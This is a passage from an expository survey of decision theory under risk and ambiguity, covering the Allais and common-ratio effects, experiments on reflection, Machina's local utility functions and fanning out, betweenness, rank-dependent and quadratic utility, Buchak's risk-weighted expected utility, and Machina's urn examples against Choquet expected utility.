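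Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that errors in utility don't translate evenly into errors in money. Suppose a person whose utility is the square root of the prize is asked what sure amount is as good as an 80 percent chance of $100. The chance has expected utility 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the correct answer is $64. If an error of 1 in either direction affects the comparison, the person says $49 or $81, which average $65. Dividing both probabilities by four changes the question to what amount, received with a 25 percent chance, is as good as a 20 percent chance of $100. The correct answer is still $64, but the same error is now four times as large relative to the utilities involved, so the person says $16 or $144, which average $80. Comparing the averages would suggest an Allais preference that the person doesn't have. With errors of other sizes, the averages can differ in either direction. Counting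 how many people give a larger second answer avoids this problem, but the count can mislead if a person's two errors are correlated.

In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, Schneider and Shor (2016) found that people's answers differed systematically depending on whether they chose between, priced or rated for happiness the same common-ratio options.

A simpler reason for the disagreement is that the experiments used different prizes and probabilities. McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range than earlier experiments, which had kept the sure sum between 75 and 100 percent of the gamble's average payoff. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the majority test to McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the Allais and reverse patterns each appeared in 10 percent of designs. They then tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on a model of someone who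 violates the axiom. Only 383 produced the Allais pattern, and in all of these the sure sum was within 20 percent of the gamble's average payoff. Elsewhere, one option was so much better that the violation never showed in the choices. The effect thus seems to be common when the options are closely matched but a poor guide to choices in general.

Chambers and Echenique (2026) measure the size of this violation in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*. Using published estimates of how people weigh probabilities, they calculate that raising the 25 percent chance of 3,000 to 27 percent is enough to make people prefer it to the 20 percent chance of 4,000, which removes the conflict. They also prove that if an agent's violations of independence are all small in this sense, some expected utility function is close to a utility function that describes the agent's choices exactly.

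In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of the two effects across many prizes and probabilities. They found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility can explain, and proposed a new model based on a gamble's upside potential.

### Whether people change their minds

Savage made the Allais choices himself when Allais put the problem to him in Paris in 1952. On reflection, he changed them to fit the sure-thing principle and concluded that he had corrected a mistake. If most people would do the same, the experiments would be evidence of human error and give no reason to doubt the axiom.

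In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people an Allais problem with hypothetical prizes, showed each of them an argument against their choice, and asked them to choose again. Those who had violated the axiom read Savage's argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. The Allais pattern was still the most common afterwards.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people who played for real money. Before reading the arguments, 60 of them violated the axiom, and the two patterns were about equally common. Afterward 61 violated it, 50 with the Allais pattern and 11 with the reverse. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, including most of those with the reverse pattern, while Allais's persuaded 31 of 87. Reflection therefore seems to remove violations that nobody would defend, and to leave or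 even create those supported by an argument. However, nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern, which may account for some of the difference.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first described rules such as independence in general terms and asked people which ones they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with real money depending on the answer. The participants then chose between lotteries and saw any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both unchanged. About 83 percent wanted to follow independence, and three quarters of these then violated it. Of the people with a conflict, 34 percent changed their choices and 16 percent dropped the rule, so about half did neither.

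Nielsen and Rehbeck also included control rules without the appeal of the standard ones. Sixty percent of participants selected all six standard rules, and 64.5 percent selected none of the controls, so participants were not simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes asking people to endorse a rule in the abstract from confronting them with an argument about choices they have already made. In a 2024 version of that study, about 70 percent of the violations that had a clear interpretation were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

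The difference in method matters because people can accept a general rule without having thought of the cases where it is least attractive. When such a case comes up, they can become consistent by either changing their choice or giving up the rule, and consistency alone doesn't favour one over the other. Persistence doesn't prove that a violation is rational, since some people may keep the Allais choices because they haven't followed the argument against them. Others may give up those choices out of deference to the experimenter. Whether rationality requires the axiom depends on the arguments themselves, and the number of people they persuade is at best indirect evidence of how good those arguments are.

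Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, point out that economists usually infer people's attitudes to risk from their first answers, which may contain mistakes. They show people their inconsistent choices, broken into steps simple enough to be self-evident, and let them answer again. A financial adviser who uses the revised answers can correct a client's mistakes without overruling the client. But if the client has worked through the ticket table and still wants both the certain $1 million and the 10 percent chance of $5 million, an adviser who insists on the axiom is replacing the client's preference with a different one.

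## Machina's analysis without the axiom

By 1982 psychologists and economists had documented many violations of the independence axiom, but economists still had no other theory that let them easily analyse insurance, investment and much else. Defenders of expected utility argued for keeping it until something better came along. In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, Machina (1982) replied that most of the theory's results don't depend on the axiom. He derived them from the weaker assumption that preferences are smooth in the probabilities. He then added a condition, now known as fanning out, to account for the Allais choices. Smoothness doesn't imply fanning out, so evidence against fanning out doesn't undermine the rest of the analysis.

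### Local utility functions

Let V(F) be a number that represents how much an agent likes lottery F, with larger numbers for better lotteries. For an expected utility maximizer, V is linear in the probabilities. Machina keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity but replaces linearity with differentiability, so that V is almost linear among lotteries close to F, much as a curved surface looks flat from nearby. Each lottery F then has its own local utility function U(x; F), and for any lottery G close to F,

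V(G) − V(F) ≈ ∫U(x; F)(dG − dF).

With finitely many prizes, the right-hand side is the sum over all prizes x of U(x; F) times the change in the probability of x. The error becomes negligible relative to the distance between the two lotteries as G approaches F. Machina measures this distance by the area between their cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of receiving x or less.

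U(x; F) is the derivative of V with respect to the probability of x. We can't raise one probability without lowering another, so only differences in U matter. U(y; F) − U(x; F) is the rate at which V rises as probability moves from x to y, starting from F. If that rate is 3, moving one percentage point of probability from x to y raises V by about 0.03.

An expected utility maximizer has the same local utility function at every lottery. Other agents' local utility functions vary from lottery to lottery, but each agent responds to small changes in a lottery F as an expected utility maximizer with utility U(x; F) would. An observer who saw only choices among lotteries close to F would therefore find that they almost exactly satisfy the independence axiom.

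The traveller who had to pack before learning the destination has two local utility functions. When the chance of the tropical trip is above 4/7, the traveller packs light clothes and the local utilities are 10 for the tropics and 2 for the Arctic. Below 4/7, they are 4 and 10. At 4/7, V has a kink, so no local utility function exists there.

### From small changes to large ones

To compare two lotteries that are far apart, we can move from F to G in small steps through the mixtures F_α = αG + (1−α)F and add up the changes:

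V(G) − V(F) = ∫₀¹ [∫U(x; F_α)(dG − dF)] dα.

If every step from F to G is an improvement, G is better than F. Machina uses this fact to extend results about expected utility to agents who violate independence.

A mean-preserving spread moves probability away from the middle without changing the average, as when an even chance of $40 or $60 replaces a sure $50. An expected utility maximizer dislikes all such spreads exactly when its utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. If all of an agent's local utility functions are concave, each small step towards the spread makes things no better, so the agent never prefers the spread. If some local utility function isn't concave, the agent will prefer some small spread near the corresponding lottery. An agent is therefore averse to mean-preserving spreads exactly when all its local utility functions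 are concave. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends this equivalence to gambles whose prizes have several dimensions.

Two other standard results carry over in the same way. An agent always prefers to move probability from smaller to larger sums exactly when all its local utility functions are increasing. One agent is at least as risk-averse as another exactly when its local utility function at each lottery is at least as concave as the other's.

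These tests can expose faults in a proposed theory. Machina's (1985) *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* lists, with a reference to Allais, a formula that values a lottery at its average utility minus a multiple of the variance of utility. If the multiple is 1, the local utility of a prize with utility u is u − u² + 2uū, where ū is the lottery's average utility. This falls as u rises once u is more than ½ above the average, so the agent will sometimes dislike an improvement in a prize. For example, a 10 percent chance of a prize with utility 0.9, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.09 − 0.0729 = 0.0171. Raising the prize's utility to 1 lowers the lottery's value to 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01.

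The local utility functions also determine how much of the independence axiom still holds. An agent may prefer lottery A to lottery B but reverse that preference when each is mixed with some third lottery in the same proportions. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) shows that the local utility functions jointly characterize the comparisons that no such mixing can reverse. If A has at least as much expected utility as B under every local utility function, the agent will like the mixture containing A at least as much as the one containing B, whatever the third lottery and the proportions.

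### A quadratic example

After linear functions, the simplest are quadratic ones, and Machina uses the form

V(F) = ∫R dF + ½(∫S dF)²,

where R and S are functions of the prize. Let m = ∫S dF, the average of S under F. Moving a small probability ε from x to y changes the first term by ε[R(y) − R(x)] and changes m by ε[S(y) − S(x)]. The change in ½m² is approximately m times the change in m, so the local utility function is

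U(x; F) = R(x) + mS(x) = R(x) + S(x)∫S dF.

As F improves, m rises and S counts for more. If S is more concave than R, the agent becomes more risk-averse.

Take Allais's prizes of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Let R be the prize in millions, and let S be 7 for either winning prize and 0 for nothing. The agent then values a lottery at its average prize in millions plus 24.5 times the square of the probability of winning. If q is that probability, m = 7q, and the local utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 + 49q for $1 million and 5 + 49q for $5 million:

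| Starting lottery | Utility of $0 | Utility of $1M | Utility of $5M | Points needed to offset one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for certain | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 11% chance of $1M | 0 | 6.39 | 10.39 | 1.6 |
| 50% chance of $1M | 0 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 6.4 |
| $1M for certain | 0 | 50 | 54 | 12.5 |

The last column shows how many percentage points of probability must move from $1 million to $5 million to make up for one point that moves from $1 million to nothing. This number is also the slope of the agent's indifference curve in the probability triangle. An agent who starts with nothing judges small chances by their average payoff. An agent who starts with a sure million loses 50 units of utility if the million becomes nothing and gains only 4 if it becomes $5 million.

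Allais's gamble moves ten percentage points of probability from $1 million to $5 million for every point it moves to zero. The agent needs about 12.5 points to give up a sure million, but only about 1.6 when starting from an 11 percent chance of $1 million. It therefore makes both of the popular choices, keeping the sure million in the first case and taking the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second. The exact values give the same result. The sure million is worth 25.5 and the gamble about 25.4, while the 11 percent chance of $1 million is worth about 0.41 and the 10 percent chance of $5 million about 0.75.

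This formula can also describe an expected utility maximizer who has to prepare for the draw. The maximum of am − ½a² over a is ½m², reached at a = m. We can therefore read V as the highest expected utility available to someone who chooses a level of preparation a before learning the prize x, and whose utility is then R(x) + aS(x) − ½a². Someone who will probably win prepares more, and so has more to lose if the prize turns out to be nothing. The local utility function at F is this person's ordinary utility function when a is at its best level for F, up to a constant. This can't explain the Allais choices when the draw follows immediately, since that leaves no time to prepare.

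### Fanning out

Smoothness alone allows an agent's risk aversion to vary from lottery to lottery in almost any way, so it predicts little. Machina therefore proposed a regularity that he called Hypothesis II. Economists measure the concavity of a utility function at x by −U″(x)/U′(x), the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion. Under Hypothesis II, if F* results from F by moving probability to better prizes, then for every x,

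−U″(x; F*)/U′(x; F*) ≥ −U″(x; F)/U′(x; F).

Under this hypothesis, people become more risk-averse, or at least no less so, as their prospects improve. The indifference curves in the probability triangle therefore fan out, getting steeper toward the upper left and flatter toward the lower right. Expected utility maximizers also satisfy the hypothesis, because their indifference curves are parallel lines, which are the borderline case.

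Both Allais patterns follow if the indifference curves fan out far enough. In the common-consequence problem, the line joining each pair of options has slope 10. If the curves are steeper than this at the left edge of the triangle, where the original pair lies, the agent prefers the sure million. If they are flatter than this at the lower right, where the altered pair lies, the agent prefers the 10 percent chance of $5 million.

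In the common-ratio problem, the sure 3,000 is at (0, 0) and the 80 percent chance of 4,000 is at (0.2, 0.8). Dividing the probabilities of winning by four moves these options to (0.75, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). The line joining each pair of options has slope 4. An agent whose indifference curves are steeper than 4 at the left and flatter than 4 at the lower right takes the sure 3,000 but prefers the 20 percent chance of 4,000 to the 25 percent chance of 3,000.

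Fanning out also rules out the reverse pattern. If someone prefers the 11 percent chance of $1 million to the 10 percent chance of $5 million, the indifference curve that starts at the 11 percent chance must pass above the 10 percent chance. The curve that starts at the sure million is further left and at least as steep at each step, so it must pass above the original gamble. This person must then prefer the sure million to the gamble. The same reasoning applies to the common-ratio problem.

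Machina uses the coin in Samuelson's argument to explain fanning out intuitively. Someone who would have received a fortune on tails may regard heads as bad luck and not want to bear any further risk. If tails would have brought nothing, heads is good luck, and the same person may be willing to gamble. Kenneth Arrow suggested to Machina that this resembles a common assumption about wealth, that people are more cautious after a loss and less cautious after a gain. Here the loss or gain is relative to what tails would have brought.

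### Other evidence for fanning out

Machina argued that the same hypothesis could explain several other findings. Kahneman and Tversky repeated the common-ratio problem with losses instead of gains and found the opposite pattern. People gambled to avoid a sure loss but became more cautious when the chances of losing were scaled down. This fits fanning out, because scaling down the chance of a loss improves a person's prospects, whereas scaling down the chance of a gain worsens them. Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald observed Allais-type violations in rats choosing between gambles for food.

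Another finding comes from a common way of measuring utility. We set u(0) = 0 and u(M) = 1 for some large sum M, and ask which sure amount, c, is as good as an even chance of M or nothing. Its utility must be ½. The sure amount that is as good as an even chance of c or nothing must then have utility ¼. We can also find an amount with utility ¼ in one step, by asking which sure amount is as good as a one-quarter chance of M. Expected utility requires the two answers to be equal. If the curves fan out, the one-step answer is larger, because the person is less risk-averse about poor prospects and so prefers a one-quarter chance of M to an even chance of c. In 1974 Uday Karmarkar measured four people's utility with several probabilities. For three of them, higher probabilities consistently produced higher utility curves, as fanning out predicts.

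Fanning out also matters for policy. Suppose a nuclear plant could be redesigned so that an accident would be less likely but somewhat more harmful. Under expected utility, the reduction in probability needed to justify the extra harm is proportional to the initial probability. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is enough when the risk is 1 percent, a reduction of 0.2 points is needed when the risk is 2 percent. Under fanning out, the required reduction grows less than proportionally, so it would be at most 0.2 points in this example. This is because a higher risk of an accident makes the overall prospect worse, and people are less risk-averse when their prospects are worse.

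### Evidence against universal fanning out

The later experiments are hard to reconcile with fanning out as a general rule. That rule doesn't allow the reverse pattern, but most people showed it in Baillon and colleagues' experiment, and it was the more common violation in some of the other designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues surveyed. Random errors don't easily explain these results. Such errors can also imitate the common-ratio effect, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid stress, which weakens some of the evidence for fanning out.

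The failures may be concentrated in one part of the triangle. Epstein notes in *Behavior under risk* that the evidence for fanning out is weaker in the upper part, where the chance of the best prize is high. A study of utility measurement by Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville, which Machina cites, supports this. Most of their subjects departed from expected utility in the predicted direction when the measurement used a one-quarter chance of the top prize, but when it used a three-quarters chance, as many departed in one direction as in the other.

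*Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) reports that later evidence led theorists to propose models in which the indifference curves fan out in some regions and fan in (flatten as prospects improve) in others. Local utility functions can describe such preferences too. In *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis* (first published in 1983), Machina wrote that evidence against Hypothesis II, or even against smoothness, was not really the issue, because the technique would still have been useful if it led to experiments that called for newer models. This is a reasonable defence of the technique, but without fanning out or some replacement for it, the theory loses much of its appeal, because we can describe an agent's violations of independence after observing them but can't predict their direction.

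### Preferences that are not smooth

A more technical objection is that some of the best-known alternatives to expected utility aren't smooth in Machina's sense. In rank-dependent models, the weight of a prize depends on how it ranks among the lottery's prizes. Suppose an agent facing two equally likely sums of money gives the larger a weight of 0.4 and the smaller 0.6. If both sums are $100, the lottery is worth $100. Raising one to $101 adds 40 cents, because the raised sum is now the larger. Lowering one to $99 instead subtracts 60 cents. The value of the lottery thus has a kink where the two sums are equal.

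Expected utility can also produce kinks, for example when a person's tax rate jumps at a certain income. Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, shows that these kinks behave differently from rank-dependent ones. Under expected utility, the effect of raising both sums is the total of the effects of raising each one alone, even at a kink. The rank-dependent agent gains 40 cents from raising either sum alone, but a dollar, not 80 cents, from raising both. Preferences that are smooth in Machina's original sense (Fréchet differentiable) never have these non-additive kinks. Rank-dependent preferences whose weights vary smoothly with the probabilities have them at every lottery.

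Chew Soo Hong, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra gave a partial answer in 1987 by showing that a weaker condition, Gateaux differentiability, is enough to define local utility functions and derive Machina's main results. It requires only that V change smoothly as we mix a small proportion of another lottery into F. Rank-dependent preferences can satisfy this because their kinks appear when the sums of money change, not when the probabilities do. The equivalence between concave local utility functions and aversion to mean-preserving spreads therefore still holds for them. Machina accepts this extension but finds that results about changing the payoffs usually fail. For example, an investor with smooth preferences can use the slopes of a local utility function to calculate the effect of putting slightly more money into a risky asset, as under expected utility, but this method generally fails for rank-dependent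 preferences.

The two agents treat small gambles differently. If the rank-dependent agent starts with a sure sum and takes an even chance of winning or losing t dollars, it loses 0.6t − 0.4t = 0.2t in value, so halving the stake halves the loss. For an expected utility maximizer with a smoothly curved utility function, halving a small stake cuts the loss to about a quarter, so this agent will accept any favourable gamble if the stake is small enough. The rank-dependent agent values an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 at 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 10 = −$1.60, so it refuses the gamble, and it would still refuse if both amounts were a thousand times smaller. Epstein notes that people with kinked preferences of this kind may hold none of a risky asset even when it pays more on average than a safe one.

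Real investors often stay out of the stock market or refuse small favourable bets, which seems to support kinks. But the kink matters here only if the agent starts from a sure sum or judges the gamble separately from its other risks. If the rest of the agent's wealth already varies by hundreds of dollars, the result of Mu and colleagues also applies, and the agent should accept the $11 gamble.

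## Preference models built without the axiom

Several theorists of the 1980s took a more restrictive approach than Machina. Each replaced the independence axiom with a weaker one and derived a formula from it. Each formula keeps only part of the separability that expected utility assumes. Fishburn and Wakker note that theorists developed these alternatives mainly to describe what people do, although a few authors have defended one as a standard of rationality.

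### Betweenness

Under the betweenness axiom, an agent who is indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between A and any mixture of A and B. Unlike independence, it doesn't cover mixtures with a third lottery. The indifference curves in the probability triangle are therefore still straight lines, but they need not be parallel.

The simplest formula of this kind is Chew Soo Hong's weighted utility, from 1983. Each prize x has a weight w(x) as well as a utility u(x), and a lottery is worth

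V = Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. Suppose instead that the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and that nothing has a weight of 11 while the winning prizes have a weight of 1. Allais's options are then worth:

- Sure million: 1
- Gamble: (0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1) / (0.10 + 0.89 + 0.01 × 11) = 1.09/1.10 ≈ 0.991
- 11% chance of $1 million: 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.89 × 11) = 0.11/9.90 ≈ 0.011
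- 10% chance of $5 million: 0.20 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 11) = 0.20/10 = 0.02

The agent therefore makes both of the popular choices in Allais's problem. Betweenness holds because mixing two lotteries combines their numerators and their denominators in the same proportions, so if both ratios equal V, the mixture's ratio does too. Independence fails because a lottery with a high chance of nothing has a large denominator, so it pulls a mixture's value towards its own more than in proportion to its probability.

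Dekel gives the general formula. The value of a lottery is the number v that solves Σ p(x)u(x, v) = v, with u set to 1 for the best prize and 0 for the worst. On any one indifference line, v is fixed and the agent looks like an expected utility maximizer. On another line, the utility function is different. Faruk Gul's model of disappointment aversion, from 1991, is a special case in which prizes worse than the lottery as a whole receive extra weight:

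v = [Σ(better) p(x)u(x) + (1+β)Σ(worse) p(x)u(x)] / [1 + βΣ(worse) p(x)].

With β = 10, this formula gives the same four values as above, because nothing is the only disappointing prize in any of them.

Dekel thought betweenness attractive as a norm, and Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, argue for it on the ground that people must be able to plan. If a commuter has two optimal plans, to drive if it rains and bike if it's sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny, then driving in rain and walking in sun should also be optimal. Otherwise the commuter couldn't decide what to do in rain without also deciding what to do in sun. Gul and Lantto prove that this requirement is equivalent to betweenness for anyone whose plans follow a single continuous ranking of lotteries that favours better prizes.

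People often violate betweenness as well. Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, cite an experiment by Coombs and Huang with a violation rate of 45 percent. People favoured the mixture in 59 percent of the violations and disfavoured it in the rest. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) also reports widespread violations, which were less systematic when the experimenters presented the mixtures in stages. Even so, Gul's model fitted data from nine studies much better than expected utility did, with only one more parameter.

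### Rank-dependent utility

John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, from 1982, attaches weights to positions in the ranking instead of to prizes. Order the prizes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Then

V = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n, and r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. The function r applies to the chance of doing at least as well as xᵢ, and not to the probability of each prize separately, for a good reason. If we squared each probability separately and utility were equal to money, an even chance of $100 or $101 would be worth ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101 = $50.25, less than a sure $100.

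Take an agent with r(p) = p² and the same utilities as before, 0, 1 and 2. Moving up from nothing to $1 million adds 1 to utility, and so does moving from $1 million to $5 million. The value of each option is therefore the square of the chance of winning at least $1 million plus the square of the chance of winning $5 million:

| Option | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
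| Sure million | 1 | 0 | 1² + 0² = 1 |
| Gamble | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1M | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0121 + 0 = 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5M | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

This agent makes both of the popular choices. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would take the riskier option each time, since its expected utility is 1.09 against 1 in the first choice and 0.20 against 0.11 in the second. For the rank-dependent agent, a 10 percent chance of moving up to $5 million adds 0.01 in either choice. Reducing the chance of winning by one percentage point lowers the value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 when the prize was certain, but by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021 when the chance falls from 11 to 10 percent.

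The same agent would not make the common-ratio choices, because dividing both probabilities of winning by four divides both values by sixteen and leaves their order unchanged. Fitting those choices requires an r with a different shape, such as the one in cumulative prospect theory.

Kahneman and Tversky published cumulative prospect theory in 1992 as a description of behaviour. It applies the rank-dependent formula separately to gains and losses, measured from a reference point such as the person's current wealth, and makes losses count for more than equal gains. In their estimates for gains, people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. An 80 percent chance gets a weight of about 0.61, a 25 percent chance 0.29 and a 20 percent chance 0.26. Even if utility is proportional to money, an 80 percent chance of 4,000 is then worth about 2,430, less than a sure 3,000. A 20 percent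 chance of 4,000 is worth about 1,043, more than the 872 for a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

### Comonotonic acts

Rank-dependent utility keeps the sure-thing principle for acts whose payoffs put the states in the same order, which economists call comonotonic. Two acts are comonotonic if no state pays more than another under one act and less under the other. Ties are allowed, so a constant act such as the sure million is comonotonic with every act.

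In this model, the weight of a state is r(chance of doing at least as well) minus r(chance of doing strictly better), with ties broken in any order. If two acts rank the states in the same order, each state has the same weight under both, and the formula is an ordinary weighted sum of utilities. A prize that the two acts share in some state therefore adds the same amount to both and cancels when they are compared.

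Allais's choices change the ranking. With the prizes on 100 tickets, both the sure million and the gamble fit a ranking with tickets 2–11 at the top, 12–100 in the middle and ticket 1 at the bottom. Both of the options with smaller chances of winning fit a ranking with tickets 2–11 at the top, then ticket 1, then 12–100. For the agent with r(p) = p², the weights are:

| Tickets | Weight if tickets 12–100 pay $1M | Weight if tickets 12–100 pay nothing |
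|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0199 | 0.0021 |
| 2–11 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 12–100 | 0.9701 | 0.9879 |

When the shared $1 million is replaced with nothing, ticket 1 no longer ranks last, and its weight falls by almost 90%. Ticket 1 is the only ticket on which the riskier option pays less, so the preference reverses.

Rank-dependent agents also violate betweenness. For the agent above, a 70.7 percent chance of $5 million is worth 0.707² × 2 = 1, the same as the sure million. A coin toss between the two gives an 85.4 percent chance of at least $1 million and a 35.4 percent chance of $5 million, and is worth only about 0.85. Chew and colleagues point out that a risk-averse rank-dependent agent, meaning one averse to mean-preserving spreads, never strictly prefers a coin toss between two lotteries it values equally to either lottery.

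### Quadratic utility

A quadratic formula can separate the two attitudes. Chew and colleagues give each pair of prizes a number φ(x, y) and value a lottery at

V = Σ Σ p(x)p(y)φ(x, y).

This can be read as the average of φ over two independent draws from the lottery. The quadratic example that Machina used to illustrate local utility functions has this form. The preferences of the agent with r(p) = p² also have this form if φ(x, y) is the smaller of u(x) and u(y). The chance that both draws give at least $1 million is the square of the chance that a single draw does, so this agent values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two draws.

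The formula rests on mixture symmetry, which requires that if A ~ B, then pA + (1−p)B ~ (1−p)A + pB. The agent may dislike or enjoy tossing a coin between two equally good lotteries, but doesn't care which gets the larger probability. For the agent above, mixing the sure million with the 70.7 percent chance of $5 million gives a value of about 0.89 whether the sure million has probability ¼ or ¾. Chew and colleagues prove that if preferences are continuous, favor better prizes and show a consistent attitude to mixing, mixture symmetry allows only preferences that are quadratic, that satisfy betweenness, or that are quadratic above or below some level and satisfy betweenness elsewhere. Separability between prizes fails in general, since φ can make one prize's contribution depend on every other prize in the lottery.

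Chew and colleagues offer this as a description of behaviour. Their evidence on the shape of the violations comes from an experiment by Chew and Waller. When the prizes were 0, 40 and 100, 32 percent of the 56 response patterns favoured mixing and none disfavoured it. When the outcomes were losing 100, losing 40 or losing nothing, 11 percent favoured mixing and 21 percent disfavoured it. This fits a model in which people enjoy mixing only when their prospects are good, but violations of betweenness were no more frequent overall than chance would produce. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) instead use the quadratic form as a normative standard for social choices, where it allows for a concern that everyone should have a fair chance.

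### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends the rank-dependent formula as a theory of what rationality permits, under the name risk-weighted expected utility. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, a critique of the theory, explains that the formula is equivalent to Quiggin's and differs only in interpretation. In Buchak's interpretation, utility measures how much the agent wants each outcome, and probability measures belief. The function r measures how the agent pursues what it wants, in particular how far it will accept a worse minimum for a better chance of something good. Buchak argues that rational agents with the same desires and beliefs may differ in r, as some people are more prudent and others more venturesome. On this view, the agent with r(p) = p² makes no mistake in the Allais choices.

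The theory also seems to justify the choices of a colleague of Samuelson's, who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would take a hundred such bets. If his utility is equal to money and r(p) = p², one bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −$25. Three bets taken together are worth about $9, and a hundred are worth about $4,155.

*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* uses this example to argue against Buchak. People face small gambles throughout their lives. If they consider these gambles together and stick to the plan that is best overall, they should accept nearly every favourable one, as an expected utility maximizer would. They can keep refusing if they consider each gamble alone, but then their choices depend on how they happen to group their decisions, and r no longer measures a stable attitude to risk. This is a strong objection to using the theory to justify everyday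 caution. It has less force in Allais's problem, because nobody expects to face that choice many times.

### Machina's urns

The models so far take probabilities as given. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Aerts, Geriente and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences Within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making*, asked 200 colleagues and friends to choose between bets on this urn. Of these, 125 preferred a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that the probability of black is below 1/3 and the second that it is above 1/3, so no single probability fits both. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

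David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility (1989) extends the rank-dependent formula to such cases by replacing r applied to a probability with a number ν(E) for each event E. ν is 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, and it never falls as an event grows, but the numbers for two separate events need not add up to the number for their union. Someone with ν(black) = ν(yellow) = ¼ and ν(black or yellow) = 2/3 can dislike unknown odds. The sure-thing principle still holds among comonotonic acts.

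In 2009 Machina argued that even this much separability is too much, with two examples about urns. Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, give these payoffs for the 50:51 example, in which 50 balls carry the number 1 or 2 and 51 balls carry 3 or 4:

| Act | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
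| f₂ | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| f₃ | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| f₄ | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

The odds of f₁ are known exactly. If the numbers split evenly, f₂ has slightly better odds because of the extra ball, but its odds are uncertain, so an ambiguity-averse person may prefer f₁. The odds of f₃ and f₄ are both uncertain, so the same person may prefer f₄ because of the extra ball.

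Choquet expected utility rules out this pair of choices. Write ν₁₂ for the weight of drawing a ball marked 1 or 2, and so on. Then

V(f₁) = u(4,000) + ν₁₂[u(8,000) − u(4,000)],

and V(f₂) is the same with ν₁₃ in place of ν₁₂. For the other act with $8,000 on ball 2,

V(f₃) = u(0) + ν₁₂₃[u(4,000) − u(0)] + ν₁₂[u(8,000) − u(4,000)] + ν₁[u(12,000) − u(8,000)],

and V(f₄) again differs only in having ν₁₃ in place of ν₁₂. So

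V(f₁) − V(f₂) = V(f₃) − V(f₄) = (ν₁₂ − ν₁₃)[u(8,000) − u(4,000)].

Anyone who prefers f₁ to f₂ must also prefer f₃ to f₄, because ball 1 always gives the best prize and ball 4 always gives the worst. Changing those two prizes does not change any prize's rank, so it cannot affect the comparison. Machina called this property tail-separability.

In the reflection example, 50 balls carry 1 or 2 and 50 carry 3 or 4:

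| Act | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₅ | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| f₆ | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| f₇ | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| f₈ | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Reading the balls in the opposite order turns f₅ into f₈ and f₆ into f₇. Since nothing distinguishes the two halves of the urn, f₅ should be as good as f₈, and f₆ as good as f₇. Someone who prefers f₆ to f₅ should therefore prefer f₇ to f₈. But Choquet expected utility ranks f₆ above f₅ only if ν₃ > ν₂, and f₇ above f₈ only if ν₂ > ν₃. The symmetry and the model together therefore require indifference between f₅ and f₆, and between f₇ and f₈. Yet a strict preference for f₆ over f₅ is easy to understand, because f₆ gives a known ½ chance of $4,000 and confines the ambiguity to one half of the urn, whereas f₅ spreads it over both.

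### Tests and replies

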